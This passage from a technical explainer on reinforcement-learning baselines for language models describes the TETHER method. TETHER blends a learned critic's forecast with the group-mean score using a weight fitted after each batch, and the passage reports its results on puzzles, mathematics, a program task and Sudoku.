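Stories have no reference answer, so the most readily available context for a critic is other drafts and their scores. For summaries, a list of the article's main facts might help, even though the article already contains them. Venkatraman and colleagues note that a critic can benefit from having information in a more convenient form, but they warn that too much context can make its predictions worse.

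They suggest giving rubrics as context and using critics that reason in writing before predicting, but they tested neither. A reasoning critic could check whether a half-written mystery still has a possible solution. It would also need much more compute than an ordinary critic, which forecasts at every token in a single pass. GPT-5's poor forecasts in Shan and colleagues' study suggest that reasoning alone may not be enough.

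### Mixing the critic with the group mean

EVPO switches between the critic and the group mean, while Venkatraman and colleagues' TETHER blends them:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average score of the other texts in the group + ρ × critic's forecast

Blending can beat both when their errors point in opposite directions. If the critic's forecast is 0.2 too high and the group's average is 0.1 too low, an equal mix is only 0.05 too high. The weight ρ (rho) starts at zero, which leaves only the group's average while the critic is still unreliable. After each batch, the method finds the value that would have predicted the batch's returns best:

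best ρ = sum of (R − b)(V − b) ÷ sum of (V − b)²

Here R is the return, b is the average score of the other texts, V is the critic's forecast, and the sums cover every token in the batch. The method smooths this value with earlier ones. It applies the result only to the next batch, so that the baseline doesn't depend on the returns it is meant to predict.

TETHER earned higher rewards than an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It beat the group mean on reasoning puzzles and formal mathematics, matched it on the program task and did worse on Sudoku. Oddly, ρ settled at its highest value on Sudoku, even though the ordinary critic had done worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic eventually predicts well on Sudoku, but that relying on it too early slows the policy's learning. They trained the critic for only 20 steps before they began training the policy, and training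 it for longer first might help.

Neither ρ nor explained variance can detect bias in the reward model, so when the reward model is biased, TETHER gives more weight to a critic that has learned the bias than to one that judges quality correctly.
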